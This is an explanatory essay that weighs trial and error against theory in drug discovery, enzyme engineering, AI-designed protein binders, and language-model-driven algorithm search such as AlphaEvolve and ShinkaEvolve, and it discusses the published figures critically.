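*Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* reports that despite massive investment, researchers have found no evidence that results in animal models of stroke carry over to patients. Often, published results cannot even be reproduced in a second laboratory. *Managing risks in drug discovery* recounts that one company tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and could confirm the main finding of only six. In 2011 Florian Prinz and two colleagues at Bayer reviewed 67 of the company's projects and found inconsistencies with the published data in almost two thirds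 of them. The inconsistencies delayed work on the target or, in most cases, ended the project.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that good disease models fall out of use because they lead to cures, after which there is little reason to keep searching with them. Models of uncured diseases stay in use because nothing better exists, so the average quality of the models in use falls even if no individual model gets worse. This is a more specific version of the idea that the easy discoveries come first. It also fits the middle of the twentieth century, when doctors often tried new compounds directly on patients. They tested few compounds, and did it crudely, but testing on patients is a very good way to predict what will work in other patients.

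### Screening for effects or designing for a target

The dispute over trial and error has a direct counterpart in drug discovery. In target-based discovery, researchers first decide which protein to act on, then look for a molecule that does so. In phenotypic discovery, they look for a molecule that has a useful effect on cells, animals or people, and may find out how it works much later or never. Three well-known attempts to count which method has produced more drugs disagree:

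| Count | Drugs covered | Target-based | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony, 2011 | 50 small-molecule drugs of a new kind, 1999 to 2008 | 17 | 28 phenotypic, 5 other |
| Eder and colleagues, 2014 | 113 drugs of a new kind, 1999 to 2013 | 78 | 33, of which 8 phenotypic |
| Sadri, 2023 | 1,144 small-molecule drugs of all dates | 123 | The rest |

Part of the disagreement between the first two comes from biologics, which are mostly antibodies and other proteins. Researchers generally make an antibody to bind a target they have already chosen. David Swinney and Jason Anthony listed 25 new biologics separately from the small molecules. If we count those as target-based drugs, the target-based approach leads by 42 to 28.

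Much of the remaining difference comes from how "phenotypic" is defined. Jörg Eder and two colleagues at the drug company Novartis used the word only for tests of a large number of compounds with no target in mind. They put 25 other drugs in a separate category because the search had started from a compound with known effects. *The value of translational biomarkers to phenotypic assays* uses a broader definition that covers any preclinical test in a physiological system, which would include giving a known compound to a rat. Those 25 drugs also came from people observing effects, so a reader interested in trial and error would probably group them with the eight that Eder classed as phenotypic, for a total of 33. Even then, Eder counted more target-based small molecules, at 45.

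Eder's team found that a typical new drug took 20 to 25 years from the first idea to approval, and that all but four of those found without a target originated before 1985, around when the technology for target-based discovery appeared. A count that ends in 2008 therefore misses many of the drugs that the newer method would later produce. Timing is an even bigger problem for Sadri's *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (2023). Sadri searched articles and patents going back 150 years, though nobody could have used the method for most of that time, and credited target-based tests with only 9.4 per cent of small-molecule drugs. (The figures of 123 and 1,144, which give nearly 11 per cent, come from the chemist Derek Lowe's summary, quoted in Dr. Codd Was Right's *Types is Types* (2023).) But Sadri also found that target-based drugs had never outnumbered the others in any single year,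 and the inclusion of the early decades does not explain that.

None of these counts includes failures. If companies spent most of their money on target-based projects after 1990, as they seem to have done, the target-based method could have a lower success rate despite its lead of 78 to 33. To compare success rates, researchers would need to know how many projects companies started with each method.

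Target-based and phenotypic projects also both combine theory with trial and error. A target-based project may test several hundred thousand molecules, so researchers use theory to choose the test but still find the molecule by searching. Phenotypic projects use theory too. The cystic fibrosis researchers measured effects on cells, but they knew which gene to put in the cells because geneticists had found it. Once one drug has shown that a target works, designing another for the same target is much easier. Swinney and Anthony counted 83 target-based and 30 phenotypic drugs among those that followed an earlier drug of the same kind.

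Some excellent drugs came from people who had the wrong explanation of how the drugs worked, or no explanation. Lenalidomide, a blood-cancer drug with sales of more than $12 billion in 2020, is an improved version of thalidomide. As Vincent and colleagues describe, researchers worked out how it acts only several years after its approval. Imatinib is a famous success of target-based design against a form of leukaemia, but it turned out to act on proteins other than its intended target, which probably explains why it helps against several other cancers.

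Searching for effects does not guarantee success either. Doctors found new uses for sildenafil (Viagra) and thalidomide by noticing unexpected effects in patients, but Vincent and colleagues know of no approved new use that came from a planned screen of existing drugs. Those screens used cells, which presumably predict a drug's effects in patients less reliably than observing patients does.

### The record of drugs found with AI

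*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) examined drugs from biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 drugs with Phase 1 results had succeeded (88 per cent), as had 4 of the 10 with Phase 2 results (40 per cent). The historical success rates are 40 to 65 per cent in Phase 1 and about 40 per cent in Phase 2.

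With so few drugs, the true success rate could be from about 69 to 96 per cent in Phase 1 and from 17 to 69 per cent in Phase 2. The Phase 1 improvement is therefore probably real, but the Phase 2 result is consistent with anything from a serious decline to a large improvement.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives the usual interpretation that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule and Phase 2 tests the idea behind it. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that the body absorbs and tolerates, but there is not yet evidence that it can identify which targets matter in a disease. If the Phase 1 success rate rose from 54 to 88 per cent and nothing else in Lilly's table changed, an approval would cost about 18 per cent less, a useful but not transformative saving.

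Even the Phase 1 result may owe less to AI than it seems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the chemist Andreas Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI projects have worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies use the label "AI-discovered" for anything from a little help with one step to an entire project, and that many of the results come from the companies themselves.

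*AI in Drug Discovery* lists several clear disappointments from 2023 and 2024. Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited benefit in patients. Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type did not work well, and BenevolentAI cut its staff by 30 per cent after its lead drug failed. In each case the problem seems to have been how well the drug worked, not whether chemists could make a suitable molecule.

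### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test so far of whether AI can choose a drug target. The disease gradually scars the lungs, and existing drugs slow it but do not reverse it. Insilico used one AI system to search biological data from patients' tissue for proteins that might drive the scarring, and identified one called TNIK. A separate generative model then proposed molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested some of them. Xu Zuojun, who leads the final trial, said in a statement from Insilico Medicine (2026) that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. If so, Bender's objection about familiar biology does not apply to this drug.

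Going from choosing a target to a finished molecule took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The Phase 1 trial began in 2021 and found the drug safe enough to continue testing.

The Phase 2 trial gave 71 patients at 21 sites in China either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. It measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the 95 per cent interval ran from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo, so chance could account for the difference. The trial was also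 designed mainly to check safety. Its result was a good reason to run a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that the drug works.

That trial began on 9 September 2026, when a hospital in Beijing gave the first patient a dose. Insilico calls it the first Phase 3 trial of an innovative drug from generative AI. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks. Its main measure is how fast forced vital capacity declines over a year. Xu expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if all goes well.

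On that schedule, rentosertib would reach patients in 2029 or 2030, after eight or nine years of trials and review. AI would have shortened a project of about 13 years to about 10, making it 1.3 times as fast. It sped up the choice of target and the design of the molecule, but patients still had to take the drug for as long as before. According to a Scientific Computing World article about him, the computational scientist Peter Coveney argues that, across the field as a whole, choosing a molecule was never the main obstacle.

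AI may have contributed more by proposing TNIK as a target than by speeding up the work. If the drug works, AI will have found a treatment that researchers might have missed for years, though it will not have made the trials any faster. A single success would still be little evidence of how often AI picks good targets.

### Could more intelligence shorten the trials?

So far, most AI in drug discovery has been narrow. Someone who thinks general intelligence matters more could argue that this AI has been applied to the wrong steps. A system that could read the whole medical literature, identify which animal models had given misleading results and design better ones would improve the tests themselves. Scannell and Bosley's model implies that this could be more valuable than finding many new molecules. Such a system might also design trials that need fewer patients, or stop bad projects before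 anyone pays for a trial.

Some narrow systems already try to predict which drugs will fail. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes one that predicts approval. Given one drug that succeeded and one that failed, it ranks the successful one higher about 80 per cent of the time. If a company had a predictor that good for Phase 2 and dropped the half of its projects ranked lowest, its success rate would rise from 34 to about 54 per cent, but it would lose about a fifth of the drugs that would have succeeded.

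The effect on cost depends heavily on when the company makes the prediction. If it could drop those projects before spending anything, an approval would cost about 25 per cent less. If it dropped them just before Phase 2, an approval would cost about 5 per cent more, because it would discard good drugs that it had already paid to develop. But early prediction is much harder. The approval predictor relied partly on the results of earlier trials and on previous approvals, which nobody has when choosing a new target.

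The main reply to the hope for general AI is Kelly's objection to thinkism, which is that somebody still has to run the experiments. Medicine also has few observations of people to learn from. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures, but Scannell and Bosley point out that doctors can observe the effects of only about a thousand approved drug molecules in patients. Failed trials and genetic data add a good deal of information, and a better reasoner would learn more from all of it. But if no experiment has shown what blocking a particular protein does to a human lung over a year, the data may not contain the answer.

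Better measurements can sometimes shorten the wait. Researchers testing a hepatitis C drug can measure the virus in patients' blood and detect a cure within months, instead of waiting decades to see who gets liver cancer. This works because researchers have followed enough patients to know that clearing the virus protects them. Without that knowledge, relying on a substitute measurement can be dangerous. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that irregular heartbeats led to sudden death. But in 1989 a large trial found that patients who took either of two such drugs were more likely to die than patients on a placebo.

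An AI might find a blood marker that shows within weeks whether a drug is slowing lung scarring. To test the marker, researchers would have to compare it with the lung function of patients followed for a year or more, in trials much like the one rentosertib is going through now.

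## Enzymes and other engineered proteins

A biochemist can make and test a new protein in days, whereas patients must take a lung drug for a year before anyone knows how well it works. Biochemists have also pursued similar goals with random mutation, narrow AI and general language models, which makes it easier to compare what each contributes.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Living things mostly use 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 275 has 20²⁷⁵ possible sequences, or about 10³⁵⁸. Researchers can still try a few thousand of them cheaply. Cells build proteins from instructions in their genes, so a researcher can alter a gene, put it into bacteria and let them make the protein.

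Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for directed evolution, which improves proteins through repeated mutation and selection. In her Nobel lecture, Arnold (2018) compared all possible proteins to Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish. A 1970 paper by the biologist John Maynard Smith helped her see how to search the set of possible proteins. He argued that evolution can work if single mutations lead from one functional protein to the next.

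### Evolving an enzyme for a solvent

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Subtilisin E, an enzyme that a soil bacterium secretes, cuts up other proteins. Chemists wanted enzymes that work in solvents such as dimethylformamide (DMF), because some materials dissolve poorly in water and some useful reactions fail in it. But in 40 per cent DMF, subtilisin E is only about 1/240 as efficient as in water.

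Keqin Chen and Arnold first used random mutation to look for single changes that helped, and *Enzyme Engineering for Nonaqueous Solvents* describes two of them. They then combined four such changes in one enzyme. *Tuning the activity of an enzyme for unusual environments* (Chen and Arnold, 1993) describes three more rounds of mutation and selection starting from this enzyme.

In each round, Chen and Arnold copied the gene under chemical conditions that caused frequent copying errors and put the copies into bacteria. The bacteria grew into colonies on plates containing casein, a milk protein, and the enzyme left a clear halo where it digested the casein. DMF would have harmed the bacteria, so they used a filter to move some of each colony's enzyme to a second plate, which contained casein and 35 per cent DMF. They picked the colony whose enzyme made the largest halo there and used its gene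 to start the next round.

They screened about 4,000 colonies over the three rounds and gained six more changes. The following table sets the natural enzyme's efficiency in water at 100:

| Enzyme | In water | In 20% DMF | In 40% DMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| With the first four changes | 655 | 84 | 20 |
| With all ten changes | 721 | 261 | 55 |

The paper's headline 256-fold gain compares the final enzyme with the natural one in 60 per cent DMF, and includes the effect of the first four changes. In 40 per cent DMF, those four changes multiplied efficiency by about 47, and screening the 4,000 colonies multiplied it by another 2.8. The three rounds barely improved the enzyme in water, where the screen did not select for activity.

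Selection may also have kept changes that did nothing. Three of the last six changes had almost no effect on efficiency when Chen and Arnold tested each alone in 20 per cent DMF. All three arose in the same round as a fourth change that tripled efficiency, so they may have been kept only because they occurred alongside it. But they also made the enzyme slightly more stable and might help at higher concentrations of DMF.

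There are about 10³⁰ ways to make ten changes to subtilisin, so nobody could have found this combination by testing sets of ten at random. Building on the best enzyme of each round made the search possible. But following a single path can lead to a dead end, as Chen and Arnold noted.

### Why rational design failed

Rational design means choosing changes by reasoning from an enzyme's structure and mechanism. Arnold had tried it in the 1980s with little success. Chen and Arnold called it inefficient when researchers lack a detailed structure or do not understand what produces the property they want. Researchers knew subtilisin's structure quite well, so not understanding what produced the property was probably the more serious problem. DMF affects how the enzyme folds, how tightly it holds the molecule it cuts and how fast it cuts. Each of these depends on many weak forces that partly cancel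 out, and nobody could calculate how a given change to the enzyme would alter the balance.

Reasoning might have shown where to look, however. All ten changes were in loops on one face of the enzyme, around the site where the reaction happens. Chen and Arnold suggested concentrating later mutations there, so in this case the guidance came from the trials. Testing every possible single change at 40 chosen positions would take 760 variants, compared with 5,225 for the whole enzyme.

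Directed evolution remained ahead of rational design for a long time. In 2018 it still performed better for the same purposes, according to Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel winners harnessed evolution to teach old proteins new tricks*.

### Models that suggest the next variants

Machine learning lets researchers learn from the variants that perform poorly as well as those that perform well. They test a few hundred variants, train a model to predict a variant's score from its sequence, and then test the ones with the highest predicted scores. Arnold's own laboratory was using this approach by 2019. Varying four positions in a protein gives 160,000 (20⁴) possible combinations of amino acids. Changing one position at a time requires testing only 76 new variants, but it can miss two changes that help only when combined. A model can help researchers find such pairs if its training data contain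 enough combinations to reveal the pattern.

A protein language model can suggest mutations before anyone has tested a variant. It learns from huge numbers of natural proteins by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. ESMC, a model from the research organisation Biohub (2026), learned from about 2.8 billion sequences. Researchers score a mutation by comparing the probabilities the model gives the new and old amino acids. Eris (2026) calls such models essential tools for predicting the effects of mutations and guiding directed evolution.

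A high score means that a change resembles what evolution has kept, which is less helpful when the enzyme's new job is unlike anything in nature. Seven of the ten changes to subtilisin occur in at least three of its natural relatives, so a language model might well have suggested them. But the change that raised efficiency most on its own in 20 per cent DMF, by nearly fivefold, appeared in none of the 36 relatives that Chen and Arnold could compare, so a model trained on natural proteins might have ranked it low.

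### Proteins designed from scratch

AlphaFold made it possible to check many designs without making them. It predicts a protein's shape partly by comparing related sequences, because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. Designers work in the opposite direction, from a desired shape to a sequence. RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, starts with randomly placed building blocks and adjusts them step by step until they form a plausible protein backbone. A second model, ProteinMPNN, generates sequences for that backbone. AlphaFold or a similar model then predicts whether each sequence will fold as intended, and the laboratory makes only the most promising ones.

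Much of this work aims to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target and can be a first step towards a drug. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) says that early campaigns screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, while recent methods find them among tens or hundreds.

*Latent-X* (2025), from the start-up Latent Labs, reports testing as few as 30 to 100 designs per target. Tech.eu's *Latent Labs aims to replace trial-and-error drug discovery with push-button design* (2025) reports that between 10 and 63 per cent of the company's small protein binders worked, depending on the target, and puts the usual success rate of screening random molecules well below 1 per cent. Biohub designed binders for five targets in cancer and immunology, and The Context's *Biohub's Protein World Model* (2026) gives success rates of 36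 to 88 per cent for small binders and 15 to 29 per cent for designs based on antibodies.

These figures come from the developers, who chose the targets and decided which designs were good enough to test. Results were less favourable in a public collection that Shanehsazzadeh used to compare scoring methods, where 391 of 3,532 designs, or 11 per cent, were binders. At that rate, if designs succeed independently, a laboratory needs to test 26 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one binder. At a rate of 1 per cent, it would need to test about 300.

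Enzymes are harder to design than binders because they must also catalyze a reaction. Rohith Krishna, who led the development of RFdiffusion2, told GeekWire that designed enzymes had always been at least ten times worse than natural ones. His group's new enzymes, which use a metal ion to split molecules with water, were "in the ballpark" of natural enzymes. RFdiffusion2 also solved all 41 problems in a set of difficult enzyme design tasks, while the previous version solved 16.

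Mass testing continues even though designs have improved, partly because testing has also become cheaper. Manifold Bio tested a million designs generated by an Nvidia model against 127 targets in a single experiment. It found binders for 68 per cent of the targets, but none for the other 40 or so.

### General models as protein designers

Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, studied whether the company's general model, Claude, could run a design campaign using specialised tools. People chose the targets, paid for computing and wrote a 16,000-word protocol, about a third of which was scientific guidance. Claude chose where on each target a binder should attach, installed and ran open-source design models, and picked 30 designs per target in each campaign. Two outside laboratories tested the designs.

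Of Claude's 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) bound their targets, and Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results. Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories, had run open design contests for six of the targets. Claude's designs succeeded more often than the contest entries on four of them, with no clear difference on the other two. For RBX1, one of the four and a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 contest entries.

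pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* goes too far in its title. The contests were open to non-experts, and Claude's reading list included reports or results from four of them. Shanehsazzadeh ran no matching campaign with human experts and does not claim that Claude would beat experts who had the same tools and budget. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, designed binders for three targets that held on ten times as tightly as the best contest entries.

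Claude's ranking of its own designs is a more direct measure of its judgement. Shanehsazzadeh scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if every binder comes ahead of every failure. Claude's ranking scored 0.48, compared with 0.35 for a random order and 0.52 for ranking by the specialised models' confidence alone. Claude relied largely on such confidence scores, and whatever else it considered did not improve the result.

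Neither Claude nor the specialised models predicted which targets would fail. None of the 90 designs targeting a bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose worked, although their confidence scores were almost as good as those for some successful targets. If every design had the average 27 per cent chance of working, 90 failures in a row would be practically impossible, so the average is a poor guide to how many trials a new target will need.

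In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether a general model could replace some of the specialised ones. Its GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated the shapes of small binders for five targets. A version of ProteinMPNN supplied the sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which designs to make. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Eight of these bound VEGF-A, a protein that promotes blood vessel growth, and three bound IL-7Rα, an immune receptor. Claude's campaigns with specialised shape generators had produced 54 and 49 binders for the same two targets, from 90 designs per target. The gap is large, although the studies used different laboratories and criteria.

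In another experiment, GPT-6.2 redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 redesigns (70 per cent) still bound their targets. This is easier than designing antibodies from scratch, because the originals already worked.

Computer tests gave mixed results. An internal OpenAI model succeeded on 43.7 per cent of designs for proteins built around a required fragment, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the model is clearly weak at predicting complete structures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it averaged 0.38 and Biohub's specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* reports that Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University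 of Zurich, expects specialised models to remain better at most individual tasks.

Some scientists suspect that general models partly repeat proteins from their training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI's best evidence against this is a pair of sequences that GPT-6.2 proposed for one new shape. The two sequences differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. The article also describes tests by Xinming Tu, a researcher at the company Phylo, in which Claude predicted the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein language models.

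### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

Language models can also choose experiments for robots to carry out. In 2023 Coscientist, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4 at Carnegie Mellon University, planned two well-known chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory robots. A much larger project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to improve on the best published result in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells.

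Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the loop in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 wrote recipes for the reaction mixture, 78 to a plate, with four copies of each. Software checked that the laboratory could make them. Robots in Boston mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each recipe produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next plates. In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes, most of them in six main rounds.

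The cost of a gram of protein fell 40 per cent, from $698 in the earlier published recipe to $422. The yield rose 27 per cent, from about 2.4 to 3.04 grams per litre.

People chose the problem, wrote the robots' instructions, prepared the materials and fixed early errors in dispensing. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when they changed several things at once. GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis software and the rival group's paper, and Ginkgo's staff supplied a better DNA template and cell extract. Buntz (2026) also points out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the credit is hard to divide.

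A litre of the old mixture cost $1,676 and a litre of the cheapest new one cost about $1,280, so the higher yield and the lower cost per litre contributed roughly equally to the saving. But the ingredients that GPT-5 could vary account for only about a sixth of the fall in cost per litre. The rest came from using less cell extract and DNA, and the laboratory's standard procedure set those amounts. GPT-5's recipes still deserve some credit for keeping the yield high with less of both.

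Before it had access to the rival paper, GPT-5 also suggested replacing expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper precursors. Several of its suggestions matched ingredients that had been critical to the rival group's success, which is evidence that general knowledge can guide a search. A second language model, which reviewed the proposed experiments in the role of a senior scientist, was less useful, because the best recipes came from plates it had scored low as well as plates it had scored high.

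The small wells were an imperfect test of how recipes would perform in larger tubes, where reactions get more oxygen. Of the six best recipes, the one that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield in the wells. When Smith and colleagues used one of the six to make twelve other proteins, they could detect only nine, so a recipe that is cheap for one protein may need more work for another.

The experiment shows that a language model can direct thousands of useful trials. However, Smith and colleagues do not report a run in which ordinary optimisation software chose the recipes under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether the model needs fewer trials than a simpler method would.

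### How many trials the models save

Narrow models have cut the number of candidate binders a laboratory must test by a factor of a hundred or more. Knowing which sugarcane plants to cross cut the number of trials the breeders in Barbados needed by a factor of five to seven. But much of the trial and error now happens on computers. Claude's instructions required it to generate at least 350 candidate backbones for each target before choosing 30 designs, and a campaign on a single target had a computing budget of $10,000.

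The reduction in trials also depends on a good predictor, which for proteins came from a large stock of known structures. Nobody has comparable data on how twenty ingredients affect the yield of a reaction, and on that problem GPT-5 used nine times as many trials as Chen and Arnold's three rounds. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science, and that description fits this case.

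So far, general models clearly add labour and flexibility. Claude worked on 14 targets at once for 48 hours, making choices at every step that would otherwise have taken an expert's time. The evidence that it also makes better choices is weaker. To test this, researchers could give Claude, a human expert and a fixed script the same specialised models, targets and computing budget, then send all three sets of designs to one laboratory.

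## Algorithms and proofs found by language models

A computer can score in minutes a program that packs circles into a square, and a proof checker gives the same result every time. A protein designer, by contrast, waits days to learn whether a design binds its target. Fast tests let researchers repeat a search with and without selection, or with a strong and a weak model, so they can measure how much selection and the model's strength each contribute instead of inferring it from the finished result.

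### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

In December 2023 Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, an evolutionary search in which a language model makes the changes. FunSearch showed the model some of the best versions of a short function found so far and prompted it to write a new one. It then ran the new function, scored its output and added the function to the collection used for later prompts.

AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in May 2025, extends the loop to whole programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *AlphaEvolve*. The user supplies a working program, however crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives each version one or more scores. In each round, AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the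 user provides, such as equations or a research paper. A language model replies with edits to the parent. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, evaluates the new program and stores it with its scores.

The system runs small, easy tests on new programs first, and runs tests that need more computation only on the programs that do well. Its database also keeps good programs of different kinds in partly separate populations, so that later programs don't all descend from one early success.

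AlphaEvolve combines two of Google's Gemini models to get both more trials and better guesses. The smaller, faster model produces many suggestions, and the larger one occasionally produces better ones. The earlier FunSearch relied more on the number of trials. It used millions of suggestions and did not improve with a larger model, whereas AlphaEvolve does improve with one and needs only thousands of suggestions. AlphaEvolve's prompts also contain much more information, and the two systems worked on different problems, so the larger model may not account for all of the apparent thousandfold reduction in trials.

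### Multiplying matrices

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method of multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 56 years nobody found a method with fewer than 49 that works for ordinary numbers and that programmers can apply repeatedly to larger matrices.

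Any such method corresponds to a way of writing a particular three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple pieces, one for each multiplication. AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for these pieces rather than proposing them directly. The program started from random numbers and adjusted them to reduce the error. The evaluation function ran each version of the program from many random starting points and recorded the smallest number of pieces that worked and how often the program reached that number. It also rounded the entries to whole or half numbers so that an approximate answer could not pass as exact.

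The successful program came from 15 rounds of edits. Among other changes, the model added random noise to help the search escape dead ends and a penalty for entries far from integers or half-integers. The program found a method that uses 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

For two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five levels of the new method take (48/49)⁵, or about 90 per cent, of the multiplications that Strassen's method takes. But the new method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so it does not help with matrices of real numbers, which are far more common in practice.

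Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. The mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to state them.

### Results in use

AlphaEvolve's most useful early result was a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, new jobs cannot use any processors still idle on it. If a job would take a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, the new rule gives that machine a score of −(c + m + m/c + c/m). The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would take similar shares of both resources. A simulator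 scored the candidate rules on records of past workloads. The best rule also did well on newer records, and after Google adopted it everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later applications of the system. In DNA sequencing, it improved a model that corrects reading errors, which cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30 per cent. It also improved a model for electricity grids, which then found a workable way to route power in more than 88 per cent of cases, up from 14 per cent. The system found quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, and reduced unnecessary writing of data in a Google database by 20 per cent.

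These are the company's own figures, and the list leaves out unsuccessful attempts. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The transport company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4 per cent, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the routes had totalled about 144,000 kilometres, which one or two long-distance lorries might cover in a year. Still, people are using these results, and most came from repeated small changes to a program that already worked.

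### Searching without selection

Novikov and colleagues tested what each part of AlphaEvolve contributes by removing the parts one at a time. They used two tasks, multiplying matrices and arranging spheres, and ran each version three times. In one version, the model always received the original program, never its own earlier attempts. In another, tested only on the matrix task, a small model made all the suggestions. Both versions did clearly worse than the full system with the same computing budget.

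In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) describe a similar experiment at the Japanese company Sakana AI. Their open-source system needs far fewer trials than AlphaEvolve on at least one problem, which is to place 26 circles in a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's packing after trying only 150 programs.

ShinkaEvolve picks each parent program with a probability proportional to s/(1 + N), where s rises with the program's score and N is the number of offspring it already has. A good program is therefore picked often at first, but less often as its offspring increase. Lange and colleagues compared this rule with always picking the best program and with always returning to the original. Picking the best gave quick progress that soon stalled, while returning to the original did worst.

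However, a system that always returns to the original cannot favour better programs or build on any earlier program. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, separated these two effects with two simple methods. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best one. The second also shows the model some of its earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score.

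They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. All three used models from the same family, equally sparse instructions and $20 of computing per problem. Some of the results were:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent attempts | Building on random earlier attempts | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
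| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Independent attempts beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied it on two. Attempts that built on random earlier ones beat it on four and tied it on two. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck may explain some of the differences. Bias against it seems unlikely, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, and Gideoni did part of the research there.

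At this budget, choosing parents by score added little. Selection still mattered, because every method kept its best program at the end, and many of the programs ran numerical searches that also kept what worked. The low-budget methods can fall far short of AlphaEvolve, which reached 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so this comparison does not establish whether selection made the difference.

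Building on earlier attempts mattered more in machine-learning competitions. Each method had 24 hours to train a good predictor and was compared with AIDE, a system designed for such contests. Independent attempts matched or beat AIDE in two of ten competitions, while attempts that built on earlier ones did so in six.

However, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that a system that keeps editing its earlier programs may spend too long on a poor approach. Lange and colleagues had similarly found that when they gave ShinkaEvolve good starting solutions to the same set of problems, it improved them by about 2.3 per cent on average but usually stayed close to the original approach.

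### Better questions and noisier tests

The instructions people gave the model before the search could matter more than the search method. The standard instructions for ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing problem include expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with these hints, but in one of three runs without them.

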